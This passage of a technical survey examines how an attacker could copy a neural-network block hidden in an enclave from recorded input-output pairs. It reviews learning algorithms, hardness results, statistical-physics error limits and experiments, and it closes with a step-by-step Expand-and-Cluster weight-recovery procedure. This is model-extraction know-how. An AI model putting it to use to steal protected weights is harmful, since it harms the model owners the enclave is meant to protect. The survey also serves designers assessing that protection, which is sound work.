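With Gaussian inputs, simple averages over the pairs reveal the directions of the weights. Multiply each output y by the matrix xxᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix, and average over all pairs. For a single ReLU neuron without a bias and with a weight vector w of length 1, the average approaches 0.4·wwᵀ, so all its columns point along w. For a network with k neurons and one output, it approaches

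0.4 · (a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₖwₖwₖᵀ)

and the columns lie in the space spanned by the k weight vectors. The network's output depends only on the part of x inside that space. Once the attacker has found it, they can ignore the other directions and fit a function of k variables instead of 768.

This fails when positive and negative outgoing weights cancel. Consider

f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2

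which takes eight ReLU neurons, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). It equals −0.41 at (1, 0) and 0.59 at (1, 1), yet its average of y(xxᵀ − I) is exactly zero, because the contributions of the two positive terms and the two negative terms are the same matrix. Suppose f depends on an unknown plane in a 768-dimensional input space. To find the plane this way, the attacker has to move on to averages of y times products of four coordinates, and there are 768⁴, or about 350 billion, of those. Adding more directions with alternating signs cancels the fourth-order averages as well, and then higher ones.

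*Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gave the first algorithm for such networks whose cost is polynomial in the input dimension d and in 1/ε for any fixed number of neurons. However, the power to which it raised them grew faster than any polynomial in k. *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (2023) reduced that power to order k². Diakonikolas and Kane reduced it to order k, for a cost in both pairs and time of

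(dk/ε)^O(k)

The algorithm computes the averages up to an order proportional to k and finds a subspace outside which they are all small. The hard part of the proof is showing that the higher-order averages, which the algorithm does not compute, must then be small too. The algorithm then fits a polynomial inside the subspace. An attacker who only wants a working copy could use the output, even though it is a complicated function and not a ReLU network. But the algorithm is impractical for all but the smallest blocks. With 768 inputs, five neurons, ε = 0.1 and the unknown constant in the exponent set to 1, the formula gives about 8 × 10²² input-output pairs.

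### Lower bounds for methods based on averages

All these algorithms use averages, and researchers have proved limits on what algorithms can learn from averages. In the statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function of the input and output and receives only that function's average over all pairs, up to a small error. A correlational algorithm may only request averages of functions of the form y·g(x). Gradient descent on the squared error is correlational. The gradient for a weight θ is the average of 2(ŷ − y)·∂ŷ/∂θ, where ŷ is the student's output, so y appears only multiplied by a function of x.

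Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that, on some networks with k neurons, any correlational algorithm needs at least d^Ω(k) samples or computing steps, where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. This bound grows exponentially with k and nearly matches what their own algorithm uses. The proof depends on cancellations like the one in f.

The lower bound covers only methods limited to correlations, though, and an attacker can use other methods. For the network f above, the average of y²(xxᵀ − I) is positive in every direction within the hidden plane and zero outside it. Squaring the outputs therefore reveals the plane in a 768 × 768 matrix, while the plain outputs reveal it only in a table of 350 billion numbers. The lower bound is evidence that gradient descent can perform poorly on some wide blocks, but it doesn't rule out a fast method of another kind.

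Cancellation can't happen when every outgoing weight is positive. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first algorithm for this case whose running time is polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together. The algorithm first subtracts the best linear fit. Since ReLU(z) − z/2 = |z|/2, this leaves a positive sum of absolute values, so the attacker only needs each weight vector up to its sign.

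The algorithm then picks a random probe vector u and estimates a matrix proportional to

a₁|w₁·u|²ᵖ w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₖ|wₖ·u|²ᵖ wₖwₖᵀ

A high power 2p magnifies small differences in how well the neurons line up with u. If one neuron's product with u is 1.2 times the next largest, a power of 20 turns this into a factor of 38, and the matrix's main direction is then close to that neuron's weight vector. Many probes produce a list of rough candidates. The algorithm repeatedly improves them, tests each against the data, and discards duplicates until at most k remain. An ordinary regression then finds the outgoing weights. (Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, claims essentially the same result, but Diakonikolas and colleagues say that the paper lacks most of the proof details.)

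In a real block, some neurons raise a given output and others lower it, so the outgoing weights have mixed signs. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the mixed-sign case without biases as still open, and the correlational lower bound rules out simply extending their method to it.

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that if a standard kind of cryptographic problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every one-hidden-layer network from Gaussian inputs when the outputs have even a little Gaussian noise. The proof starts from a single neuron with a periodic activation function, which wide networks can imitate. An enclave that added noise to its outputs would reproduce the noisy setting, but this would not give its network the specially constructed weights used in the proof.

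### Two hidden layers without noise

Some networks with two hidden layers are hard for statistical-query algorithms to learn even when the outputs have no noise. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that any such algorithm, including one that may square the outputs, needs either more queries than any polynomial in d or unrealistically precise averages to reach a small error on these networks. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

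The hard networks conceal a parity, a function that indicates whether an odd number of bits in a secret subset are 1. If a guess at the subset is wrong by even one member, its parity has zero correlation with the true one, so averages can't show that a guess is nearly right. The first layer turns each Gaussian input into a bit according to its sign, using a steep ramp in place of a jump. The ramp gives intermediate values for inputs near zero, so the network also includes neurons that detect these values and push the output to zero. Daniely and Vardi invented this conversion using two extra hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues later did it with one.

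Parities also show that a bound for methods based on averages doesn't cover every algorithm. An attacker who suspected a parity could solve linear equations modulo 2 to find which of the 768 bits are in the secret subset, using little more than 768 usable pairs. So Chen and colleagues give a second proof, using networks built from a problem called learning with rounding. In that problem, the solver sees many random vectors, each with a rounded version of its product with a secret vector modulo some number. Several proposed encryption systems rely on this problem or its variants being hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that could learn every two-hidden-layer ReLU network from Gaussian inputs would give a surprisingly fast way to solve learning with rounding.

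These theorems give only weak assurance to a designer choosing what to put in an enclave. They show that some deep blocks are hard to copy and that no method can be guaranteed to work on all of them, but not that a block trained on images or text is among the hard ones. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a concealed parity. The hard networks also grow with the input dimension d. Chen and colleagues point to an algorithm for ReLU networks of any depth without biases that runs in time polynomial in d when the network size and target error are fixed, although the time rises very fast as the network gets larger or the target error gets smaller.

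Learning may be hard even when the weights are not contrived. *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition* (2018) links learning networks with random weights and low-degree polynomial activation functions to tensor decomposition, the task of splitting tables like those fourth-order averages into one simple term per neuron.

### Blocks with at least as many outputs as neurons

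The algorithms for Gaussian inputs described so far learn networks with a single output number. An attacker at an enclave boundary sees a whole output vector, which can make the problem much easier. Suppose a block has two hidden neurons with values h₁ and h₂, and outputs y = (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂). Half the sum of the two outputs is h₁, so the attacker can recover that neuron's weights as if it were a separate layer.

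If the outgoing weight matrix A has rank k, which requires at least as many outputs as neurons, then for each neuron some combination of the outputs isolates it. The attacker doesn't know A, so they need a way to recognize these combinations. *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs* (Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that works for any symmetric input distribution, meaning that x and −x are equally likely.

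Their method starts with a single neuron, y = ReLU(w·x). Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, averaging over x and −x removes the nonlinearity, and

average of yx = ½ · C · w, where C is the average of xxᵀ

Solving for w gives the weights. For example, a neuron with weight 3 and the inputs 2 and −2 has the outputs 6 and 0. The average of yx is 6, the average of x² is 4, and 2 × 6/4 = 3. The same identity provides a test. If a combination of outputs ŷ comes from one neuron, then

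average of ŷ² = 2 · rᵀC⁻¹r, where r is the average of ŷx

A mixture of neurons usually breaks this equality, because some inputs turn one neuron on and another off. Mixtures can satisfy it by accident, so the full method checks a larger set of similar equations built from averages of products of up to four factors. Only isolated neurons can satisfy all of these equations if a certain matrix, with one column for each pair of neurons, has full rank. The algorithm recovers the weights up to order and scale, using a number of input-output pairs and a computing time that are polynomial in d and 1/ε. Ge and colleagues show that a small random change to the weights and the input distribution almost always makes the rank conditions hold.

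Bakshi and colleagues prove a stronger result under a stronger assumption. With Gaussian inputs, no noise, and incoming and outgoing matrices both of rank k, their algorithm recovers the weights exactly, up to order and scale, in polynomial time. It first finds approximate weights, then uses them to set up linear equations for the exact ones. The number of input-output pairs it needs grows with the condition numbers of the two matrices, and they prove that this number must grow at least linearly with the incoming matrix's condition number. The inputs may be correlated with one another, but the algorithm then needs additional resources that depend on the condition number of their covariance matrix.

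Some blocks in image models satisfy the width condition. For example, two padded 3×3 convolutions with 64 channels and a ReLU between them, applied to a 32×32 activation, have 65,536 each of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. The matrices of the two convolutions may still lack full rank.

### Why a transformer block falls outside

The feed-forward block of GPT-2 has four times as many hidden neurons as outputs. A combination of the 768 outputs isolates one neuron only if it cancels the other 3,071. It has 768 adjustable coefficients, so it can generally cancel only 767 neurons, which leaves 2,305 mixed together. The incoming weights fail the other condition, linear independence, because they are 3,072 vectors in a 768-dimensional space.

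Bakshi and colleagues have a result for blocks with fewer outputs than neurons. It requires linearly independent incoming weight vectors, so it would cover a block with 768 inputs, 768 neurons and 100 outputs but not GPT-2's blocks. The algorithm is also slow because it needs enough input-output pairs to cover all 2ᵏ on/off combinations of k neurons. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons, and covering them all is infeasible for 768.

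There are fewer results for attention layers. Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, gave the first nontrivial guarantee for learning a whole layer from random examples. For n tokens of dimension d and h heads, their algorithm takes time (dn)^O(h³) when the weights meet certain conditions and the tokens' entries are random choices of 1 and −1. With GPT-2's 12 heads, h³ is 1,728. The algorithm uses the examples to narrow down a region that must contain the unknown weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which mainly studies chosen inputs, notes that guarantees from random examples typically need substantial assumptions about the data, the task or the training process.

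The table compares these guarantees with the layers of GPT-2, for d inputs and k hidden neurons.

| Result | Inputs | Network | Cost | Obstacle in GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | Gaussian | One output, no biases | (dk/ε)^O(k) | k is 3,072 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Gaussian | One output, no biases, positive outgoing weights | Polynomial | Mixed signs |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Gaussian | Both weight matrices of rank k | Polynomial, given the condition numbers | k exceeds inputs and outputs |
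| Ge and colleagues | Symmetric | Full-rank matrices, no biases | Polynomial | k exceeds inputs and outputs |
| Chen and Li | Random ±1 | One attention layer, h heads | (dn)^O(h³) | 12 heads |

### Real activations against the assumptions

Ge and colleagues call real inputs such as text and images "clearly not Gaussian". Their symmetry condition is much weaker than a Gaussian assumption, but activations often fail it too. In a standard ResNet, a ReLU comes directly before each block, so the block's inputs are never negative. The resulting error can be large. If the neuron with weight 3 receives only the inputs 2 and 4, equally often, it is always on and outputs 6 and 12. The average of yx is then 30 and the average of x² is 10, so the formula gives a weight of 6, twice the true value.

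One suggested fix is to add a negated copy of every input, which makes any distribution symmetric and at most doubles the labelling effort. This works only if the attacker can write into the block's input, because an attacker who can only record pairs can't learn the block's output for −x. Subtracting the average activation doesn't solve the problem either. It moves the average to zero but adds a bias to each neuron, and the network models in the table have no biases.

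The theorems also require the pairs to be independent draws. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so 500,000 pairs from 1,000 texts count as fewer than 500,000. Diakonikolas and Kane expect their method to work for most known activation functions, which would include GELU, but the algorithm of Bakshi and colleagues requires neurons that output exactly zero for negative sums, and GELU neurons don't do this.

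The block may still be easy to copy when a guarantee doesn't apply. The theorems have to cover inputs that vary equally in all 768 directions, but if the activations vary mainly in a few dozen, the attacker's problem is much smaller. Attackers also don't need a proof, since they can test a replacement on held-out pairs. Most would train a student by gradient descent. The polynomial-time algorithms avoid that method because the usual squared-error objective can have bad local optima, where training gets stuck although a perfect solution exists. Ge and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen even with Gaussian inputs.

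## Calculated limits for large random networks

The bounds in the previous section must hold for the worst possible weights, while statistical physicists study typical ones. They give a teacher network random weights and random inputs, then calculate the lowest error that any learner could reach from n input-output pairs. This gives an error for each n with no unknown constants, but it applies only to random networks and usually relies on unproved steps.

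### How the calculation works

The learner in these calculations is given everything about the teacher except its weights, including the architecture and the distribution from which the weights were drawn. Its best prediction for a new input is the average of the predictions from all possible weight settings, with more influence given to settings that fit the observed pairs better. Suppose only two settings fit, equally well, and they predict 1 and 3. Guessing 2 gives a squared error of 1 in either case, while picking one of the two predictions at random gives an error of 0 or 4 with equal probability, or 2 on average. The error of the averaged prediction is called the Bayes-optimal error, and no algorithm, however slow, can achieve a lower error on average.

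For a network with many weights, nobody can do this averaging directly, so physicists use the replica method. They need the average of ln Z, where Z is the sum, over all weight settings, of how well each one fits the pairs. The average of Zˢ is easier to calculate when s is a whole number, because it describes s copies, or replicas, of the network fitted to the same pairs. They find a formula for whole numbers, then let s approach zero, where (Zˢ − 1)/s approaches ln Z. This step has no general justification, although mathematicians have since proved its results for several simpler models.

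The formulas describe the limit of large input size d, so they depend on how the hidden width and the number of input-output pairs grow with d.

| Hidden width | Pairs | What the best learner can copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, such as five neurons | Proportional to d | Individual neurons |
| Proportional to d | Proportional to d | A linear approximation |
| Proportional to d | Proportional to d² | Linear and quadratic parts, then individual neurons |

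GPT-2's feed-forward block is closest to the lower two rows. With its 768 inputs, d² is 589,824, or about 1,180 texts of 500 tokens.

### Pairs in proportion to the input size

Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, studied teachers with one output and any number of hidden layers, each with a width proportional to d. Any activation function can be split into its best straight-line fit and a remainder. With n proportional to d, the straight-line parts combine into one linear function of the input, and the remainders behave like random noise, even though the teacher has no randomness in its output. The teacher is then exactly as hard to learn as

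y = √ρ · (θ·x)/√d + √r · (random noise)

where θ is a random weight vector, ρ is the variance of the linear part and r is the variance of everything else. For inputs with independent coordinates, the lowest possible error is

error = ρ(1 − q) + r, with q = αρ / (error + αρ) and α = n/d

q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of θ the pairs have revealed. More pairs bring q closer to 1, but the error never falls below r.

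For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose weighted sums have variance 1, ρ is 0.25 and r is 0.091 after subtracting the ReLU's average output, so the floor is 27% of the output's variance. For a network with 768 inputs, the formula gives a normalised error of 60% with 768 input-output pairs, 34% with 3,072 and 29% with 7,680. If the teacher returned only the sign of its output, even the best copy would get about 17% of signs wrong.

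The width doesn't appear in the formula. The floor rises with depth, because each layer passes on only the linear part of what it receives. If every layer's ReLU is shifted and rescaled to have average 0 and variance 1, the floor is 46% with two hidden layers and 61% with three.

Cui and colleagues showed that a simple method, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), reaches the limit when the penalty equals r/ρ. In their simulations with 500 inputs, a neural network twice as wide as the teacher did no better. An attacker with this few pairs and a single output to copy should simply fit a linear layer.

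### A quadratic activation and d² pairs

A random network of this kind has a number of weights proportional to d², so one output per pair can determine them only if the number of pairs grows like d² too. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the limit for one hidden layer of m neurons that square their weighted sums:

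y = (1/m) · [(w₁·x)² + … + (wₘ·x)²]

Multiplying this out gives y = xᵀSx, where S is a symmetric d×d matrix built from the weights. The output is linear in the entries of S, so each pair supplies one linear equation for them. Without noise, the best learner makes no error at all once n exceeds

- md − m²/2, if the hidden layer is no wider than the input
- d²/2, if it is wider.

These are the numbers of free parameters in S, to leading order. With 768 inputs, a hidden layer of 384 neurons needs 221,184 pairs (443 texts of 500 tokens), and any layer of 768 or more needs 294,912. Unlike with the low-rank linear layers described earlier, a narrower layer needs fewer pairs here, because each pair gives a new equation involving every entry of S.

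Below the threshold, the error in the noiseless case is

error = 2ακ/p, where p solves 1 − 2α = (4π²/3p) ∫ μ(t)³ dt

Now α is n/d², κ is m/d, and the error is scaled to be 1 with no data. The pairs are as informative about S as a copy of S with random noise of variance 1/p added to its entries, so a larger p means that they reveal S more precisely. The density of that noisy matrix's eigenvalues is μ. For hidden layers much wider than the input, the error simplifies to 1 − 2α. With 768 inputs, 147,456 pairs would then halve the error.

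Matching this teacher's outputs exactly wouldn't determine its weights. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)², so two pairs of neurons with different weights can have the same summed output. More generally, any rotation that mixes the hidden neurons leaves S unchanged.

Maillard and colleagues designed an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that reaches the limit for large d. It alternates between estimating S from the equations and removing noise from the eigenvalues of the estimate. Ordinary gradient descent, started from random weights on noiseless data, ended with about twice the optimal error. Picking one fitting solution at random also doubles the error, as in the example with predictions of 1 and 3. Averaging the predictions of students with different starting weights brought the error very close to the optimum. An attacker with too few pairs could likewise train several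 replacement blocks and average their outputs, though the team observed the effect only in simulations of this one kind of network.

### Ordinary activation functions with d² pairs

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, extended the calculation to general activation functions and to more than one hidden layer. They split the activation into a straight line, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, in such a way that the variances of the parts add up. For one hidden layer whose outgoing weights have equal size and random signs, the lowest error is

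error = A₂(1 − R) + A₃(1 − Q³) + A₄(1 − Q⁴) + …

A₂ is the variance of the quadratic part, A₃ that of the cubic part, and so on. R measures how well the learner has recovered the combined quadratic matrix, similar to S above. Q is the overlap between a learned neuron's weights and the teacher's, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match. The linear part does not appear because the learner recovers it almost perfectly from this many pairs.

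As n grows, the best learner goes through two phases. In the first, Q is zero and only R increases, so the learner fits a quadratic approximation of the teacher without identifying any neuron. Beyond a critical number of pairs, the learner's individual neurons begin to align with the teacher's, which physicists call specialisation. Neurons with larger outgoing weights specialise first.

The second phase matters more for some activation functions than for others. The table gives each part's share of the output variance, excluding the constant part, when the weighted sums have variance 1.

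| Activation | Linear | Quadratic | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| GELU | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| tanh(2z) | 84% | 0% | 16% |

A copy could therefore reach a normalised error of about 2% on such a teacher without identifying a single GELU neuron. For tanh(2z), its error would not fall below 16%. An attacker who only needs a working copy of a GELU network gains little from finding the specialised solution, but cannot recover any of the weights without it.

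Known algorithms may not find the specialised solution. Barbier and colleagues tested two slow sampling methods that approximate the optimal average, the common training algorithm Adam, and an extended GAMP-RIE. When the teacher's outgoing weights took only a few distinct values, these methods got stuck at the solution without specialisation. They estimate that for many teachers the escape time grows exponentially with d. This obstacle may not appear in small networks. Cui and colleagues used Adam to train a network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden neurons to an error of about 0.00001.

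The formula is less certain for activations with a quadratic part, such as ReLU and GELU. Barbier and colleagues compared it with a rigorous result for the purely quadratic network, where neurons can never specialise. For narrow hidden layers, their equations seemed to predict specialisation anyway, although the quantity the method maximises was off by no more than about 1%. They could not tell whether the discrepancy comes from the theory or from numerical error.

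### Neurons that become learnable one at a time

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated when each neuron becomes learnable. Their teacher has one hidden layer and a noisy output,

y = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + vₖσ(wₖ·x) + noise of variance Δ

where the squares of the outgoing weights v add up to 1. They consider one neuron at a time and treat the learner's remaining uncertainty about all the others as extra noise. Neuron i is learnable only if

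n·vᵢ² / (d·(Δ + ε)) > λ

where ε is the error of the best learner at that n, and λ depends only on the activation. A neuron with half the outgoing weight needs four times as many pairs at the same ε.

The threshold λ comes from weighing evidence against the number of alternatives. For a signal-to-noise ratio s, which is the left side of the inequality, the overlap q of the neuron with its true weights is the value that maximises

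s·g(q) + q + ln(1 − q), with g(q) = A₃q³ + A₄q⁴ + …

The first term is the evidence that the pairs provide for weights with overlap q. The other two are negative and reflect how few weight vectors lie that close to the true ones. For small q they are about −q²/2, which outweighs a term in q³, so a small overlap gives a lower total than zero overlap. The overlap therefore stays at zero until s reaches λ and then jumps. For tanh(2z), λ is about 19 and the overlap jumps to about 0.75.

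With several hidden neurons, the activation's linear part doesn't help to find them individually. The average of yx over the pairs is proportional to v₁w₁ + … + vₖwₖ, so simple regression recovers this sum, but it has only d entries and the hidden layer has kd weights. With a single neuron, the sum is the neuron's own weight vector up to scale, and the threshold for a ReLU disappears. The quadratic part matters more, because a term in q² can offset −q²/2 and remove the jump. Nguyen and Barbier restrict their calculation to activations with no quadratic part, such as tanh, so it doesn't cover hidden layers of ReLU or GELU neurons.

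For a numerical reading, take 768 inputs, 768 hidden tanh(2z) neurons, and noise of variance 0.01, about 1.6% of the output's variance. Let the outgoing weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The formulas then give these approximate thresholds:

| Neuron, by outgoing weight | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10th | 48,000 |
| 100th | 2.7 million |
| 768th | 140 million |

Until every neuron is learnable, quadrupling the number of input-output pairs roughly doubles the number of learnable neurons and halves the error. After that, quadrupling the pairs cuts the error to a quarter. In both regimes the error is proportional to the number of learnable neurons times d/n, so the hidden layer's effective width is the number of learnable neurons, not the total number in the enclave.

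With 200 inputs, 100 teacher neurons and 40,000 noisy pairs, a student trained with Adam had a lower error when it was narrower than the teacher, because a student of full width wasted capacity fitting noise. Adam students of a suitable width followed the predicted rates, except that they failed to learn the weakest neurons, about 5% of the total, even with many pairs. Nguyen and Barbier found good agreement between their formulas and sampling runs. However, they started those runs with the learnable neurons already set to the teacher's weights, so the runs support the predicted error and overlaps but not the predicted thresholds.

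### More than one hidden layer

The results for two or more hidden layers with d² pairs cover fewer activation functions. For two layers, Barbier and colleagues assume an activation without a quadratic part, such as tanh. They found that the layer nearest the input specialises first and deeper layers need more data, so deeper teachers are harder to learn. The product of the two weight matrices can become partly known before either matrix does, much as pairs determine only the product when the activation between the matrices is linear. For three or more layers, they assume the activation has no linear part either, and all layers then specialise at the same number of pairs.

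Nguyen and Barbier also removed the linear part for their two-layer calculation. They found that the learner gains nothing until n reaches some constant times k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first hidden layer. At that point the whole first layer and the strongest neurons of the second become learnable together. Neither can be learned first, because the learner can't know the second layer's inputs without the first layer, and can't see the first layer's effect on the output without the second.

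With one hidden layer, a few strong neurons would have become learnable long before the jump. A second layer prevents this early partial success and changes how fast the error falls afterwards. The rate for one hidden layer depends on the outgoing weights, and weights that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 slow it down until the last neuron becomes learnable. With two layers, once n is well past the jump, the error is proportional to k₁d/n, and the outgoing weights affect only the constant factor. For 768 inputs and 768 first-layer neurons, k₁d is about 590,000 pairs. If the activation kept its linear part, as in a real network, the learner could still fit a linear approximation much earlier.

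### From random teachers to a shielded block

The largest difference from the enclave case is that these calculations, like most of the guarantees in the previous section, assume each pair supplies only one output number. When the number of outputs grows with d, pairs proportional to d already provide about as many equations as there are weights, so the floor that Cui and colleagues calculated need not apply. That floor can be far too high for a linear layer followed by a ReLU. If each neuron is active on half the inputs, solving for one neuron at a time, as described earlier, recovers a 768-input layer exactly from about 1,540 pairs. With the same inputs and number of pairs, the error in recovering a single-output ReLU teacher would still be more than 40%.

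None of these four papers calculates the limit for a vector of outputs, so their pair counts probably overstate, by an unknown factor, how many pairs an attacker at an enclave boundary needs. An attacker could apply the formulas to each output separately, but that would ignore the hidden neurons that all the outputs share.

Trained weights also have structure that independent random draws lack. The Bayes-optimal error is a limit only for a learner who starts with no better guess than the random distribution. An attacker who knows the public model behind a fine-tuned block starts with a much better guess and could beat the calculated limit. Nguyen and Barbier's unequal outgoing weights make the setting somewhat more realistic. They justify the power-law pattern by analogy with word frequencies and natural images, but acknowledge that these don't directly measure the importance of neurons.

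Gaussian inputs may be the easiest of these assumptions to relax. The formula of Cui and colleagues already allows correlated inputs. Barbier and colleagues extended their theory to correlated inputs too, and it still predicted the error when the inputs were images of handwritten digits or the outputs of another network's layer. The teacher in these tests was still random.

Noise matters most for the weakest neurons. In the example with 768 tanh neurons, the last threshold is almost proportional to the noise variance, which was 0.01. A shielded block that returns its activations as 32-bit numbers adds only rounding error, which is many orders of magnitude smaller than this noise. Nguyen and Barbier's derivation assumes that the noise does not shrink towards zero, so a designer can't use the 140 million pairs in the table to estimate how many an attacker would need against a block with precise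 outputs.

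## Experiments that recover small networks from input-output pairs

The limits in the previous section assume a learner that averages over every possible setting of the weights. A real attacker would more likely train a student by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Researchers have tested how often this recovers a small teacher network, usually with far more input-output pairs than weights. Even with that much data, many students get stuck at a poor local minimum.

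### Students with the teacher's width

Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 student networks with four hidden neurons to copy a teacher network that also had four, and none reached zero error. With another four-neuron teacher, only 2 of 1,024 students did. These teachers were designed to be hard to copy, with checkerboard-like outputs.

Students can get stuck in poor local minima even with unlimited data. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, gave a computer-assisted proof that such minima exist for ReLU teachers with 6 to 20 neurons when the error is averaged over all Gaussian inputs. In their experiments, students often ended in these minima, and more often as the networks grew.

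Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) described these minima in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. Their teacher had 17 ReLU neurons with mutually perpendicular weight vectors and outgoing weights of 1. They calculated how training would proceed on unlimited Gaussian inputs from 10,000 random starts, and 13% of the runs ended at a perfect copy. In most of the others, one to four student neurons pointed away from the teacher neurons they should have matched. The remaining neurons had adjusted to offset the error, which left no gradient to turn the reversed neurons back. The final errors therefore fell into a few distinct levels, one for each number of reversed neurons.

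Some teachers are much harder to copy than others of the same size. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three types:

- "Spread-out" teachers have weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible. Half of the outgoing weights are 1 and half are −1.
- "Random" teachers have normally distributed weights and no biases in the hidden layer.
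- "Similar" teachers have weight vectors that all lie within 22.5° of a common direction, and every outgoing weight is 1.

Each student had the same width as its teacher and trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs, while the largest teacher had only 73 weights and biases. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the student became a perfect copy of a ReLU teacher with one output.

| Teacher | Spread-out | Random | Similar |
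| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 neurons, 2 inputs | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 neurons, 2 inputs | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 neurons, 2 inputs | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 neurons, 4 inputs | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 neurons, 8 inputs | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 neurons, 16 inputs | 73% | 63% | 48% |

The success rate fell as the teacher gained neurons. With 16 neurons and 2 inputs it was 10% or less for every type, although only about a fifth of those runs finished. More inputs generally helped, because the same number of neurons then has more directions to spread into. The paper describes this as a steady trend, but its success counts for ReLU drop at 16 inputs. A third of the runs at that size gave no result, so the drop may not be real.

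### Two ways to fail

Sandbrink and colleagues sort the failed students by where their neurons switch. In an out-of-bounds minimum, at least one neuron's switching point has moved beyond all the training inputs. If the neuron is now off for every input, small changes to its weights don't affect the error, so training can't turn it back on. If it is on for every input, it can stay trapped if its outgoing weight has the wrong sign.

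In an interior minimum, every neuron still switches somewhere within the data, but the neurons have settled into a bad arrangement. For example, two student neurons may both match the same teacher neuron, leaving another teacher neuron unmatched.

How students failed depended largely on the signs of the teacher's outgoing weights. When all the signs were equal, more student neurons went out of bounds, and when the signs were mixed, more students ended in interior minima. Teachers with both varied directions and mixed signs were the easiest to copy. Success with teachers that had only one of these properties was only slightly higher than with teachers that had neither.

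Making the students' outgoing weights learn faster and their hidden biases learn more slowly helped with the out-of-bounds failures, because a neuron could then correct its sign before its switching point left the range of the data. Switching to the common optimizer Adam made no such difference. An attacker can set these learning rates freely, and could also solve for the best outgoing weights at every step, since that is a least-squares problem once the hidden weights are fixed.

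### What extra width does

A student with a few more neurons than the teacher gets stuck much less often. In the 17-neuron example, the share of perfect copies rose from 13% to 59% with one extra student neuron and to 99.6% with two. Another count in the same paper gives 64% with one extra neuron and 78% with two, or 99% with two when training also adjusts the outgoing weights. One extra neuron removed the minima with a single reversed neuron, but some minima with two or more reversed neurons remained.

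Martinelli and colleagues compared strategies that used equal amounts of compute. Only 2 of 1,024 students as wide as the teacher had copied it, but 72 of 128 students eight times as wide succeeded.

*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a ReLU teacher with two inputs and three neurons for which a poor local minimum exists at every student width of three or more. Extra width therefore does not guarantee recovery, though this construction does not show that training often reaches such minima.

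Training can also appear to have stopped when it hasn't. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that two student neurons sometimes drift towards the same incoming weights while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. For example, 1,000·σ(1.001z) − 1,000·σ(0.999z) is almost exactly 2z·σ′(z), where σ′ is the slope of the activation function σ. Making the outgoing weights ten times larger and the gap between the incoming weights ten times smaller barely changes the sum, so the error falls extremely slowly and the student seems to have reached a flat minimum. They saw this in a substantial share of runs from ordinary random starts, and in every layer of networks with three hidden layers. The errors were similar to those at other minima. An attacker could detect this by looking for nearly identical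 neurons with huge outgoing weights of opposite sign.

### Expand-and-Cluster step by step

A wide student that matches the teacher still doesn't show the teacher's weights directly, because it also contains the duplicates and useless neurons catalogued earlier. Expand-and-Cluster, the method of Martinelli and colleagues, removes them by comparing several students:

1. The attacker briefly trains students of increasing width until one gets close to zero error. In most of the experiments, four times the teacher's width was enough.
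2. The attacker trains 10 to 50 students of that width on the same pairs, each from different random weights, and pushes the error as low as possible.
3. The attacker pools the incoming weight vectors of all the students' hidden neurons and groups vectors that nearly coincide. Copies of a teacher neuron turn up in student after student, while spare neurons point in arbitrary directions. The attacker discards small groups and groups whose members point in different directions, then merges each remaining group into one neuron, using the weights from the student with the lowest error.
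4. The attacker fine-tunes the resulting small network on the pairs.

The grouping depends on the activation function. For ReLU, the method compares only the directions of the vectors, because their lengths are arbitrary. For functions that allow a neuron's sign to flip, it first gives all the vectors a common sign. With GELU and similar functions, a flip leaves a linear term, which the method finds by regression. Biases were harder to recover from the groups, so the method fits them afterwards by gradient descent.

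For a network with several hidden layers, the attacker recovers the first layer, freezes it, and trains new students on the remaining layers. Martinelli and colleagues chose this slower method because the students' neurons in higher layers matched the teacher's only at "prohibitively low losses".

### Results on synthetic and trained teachers

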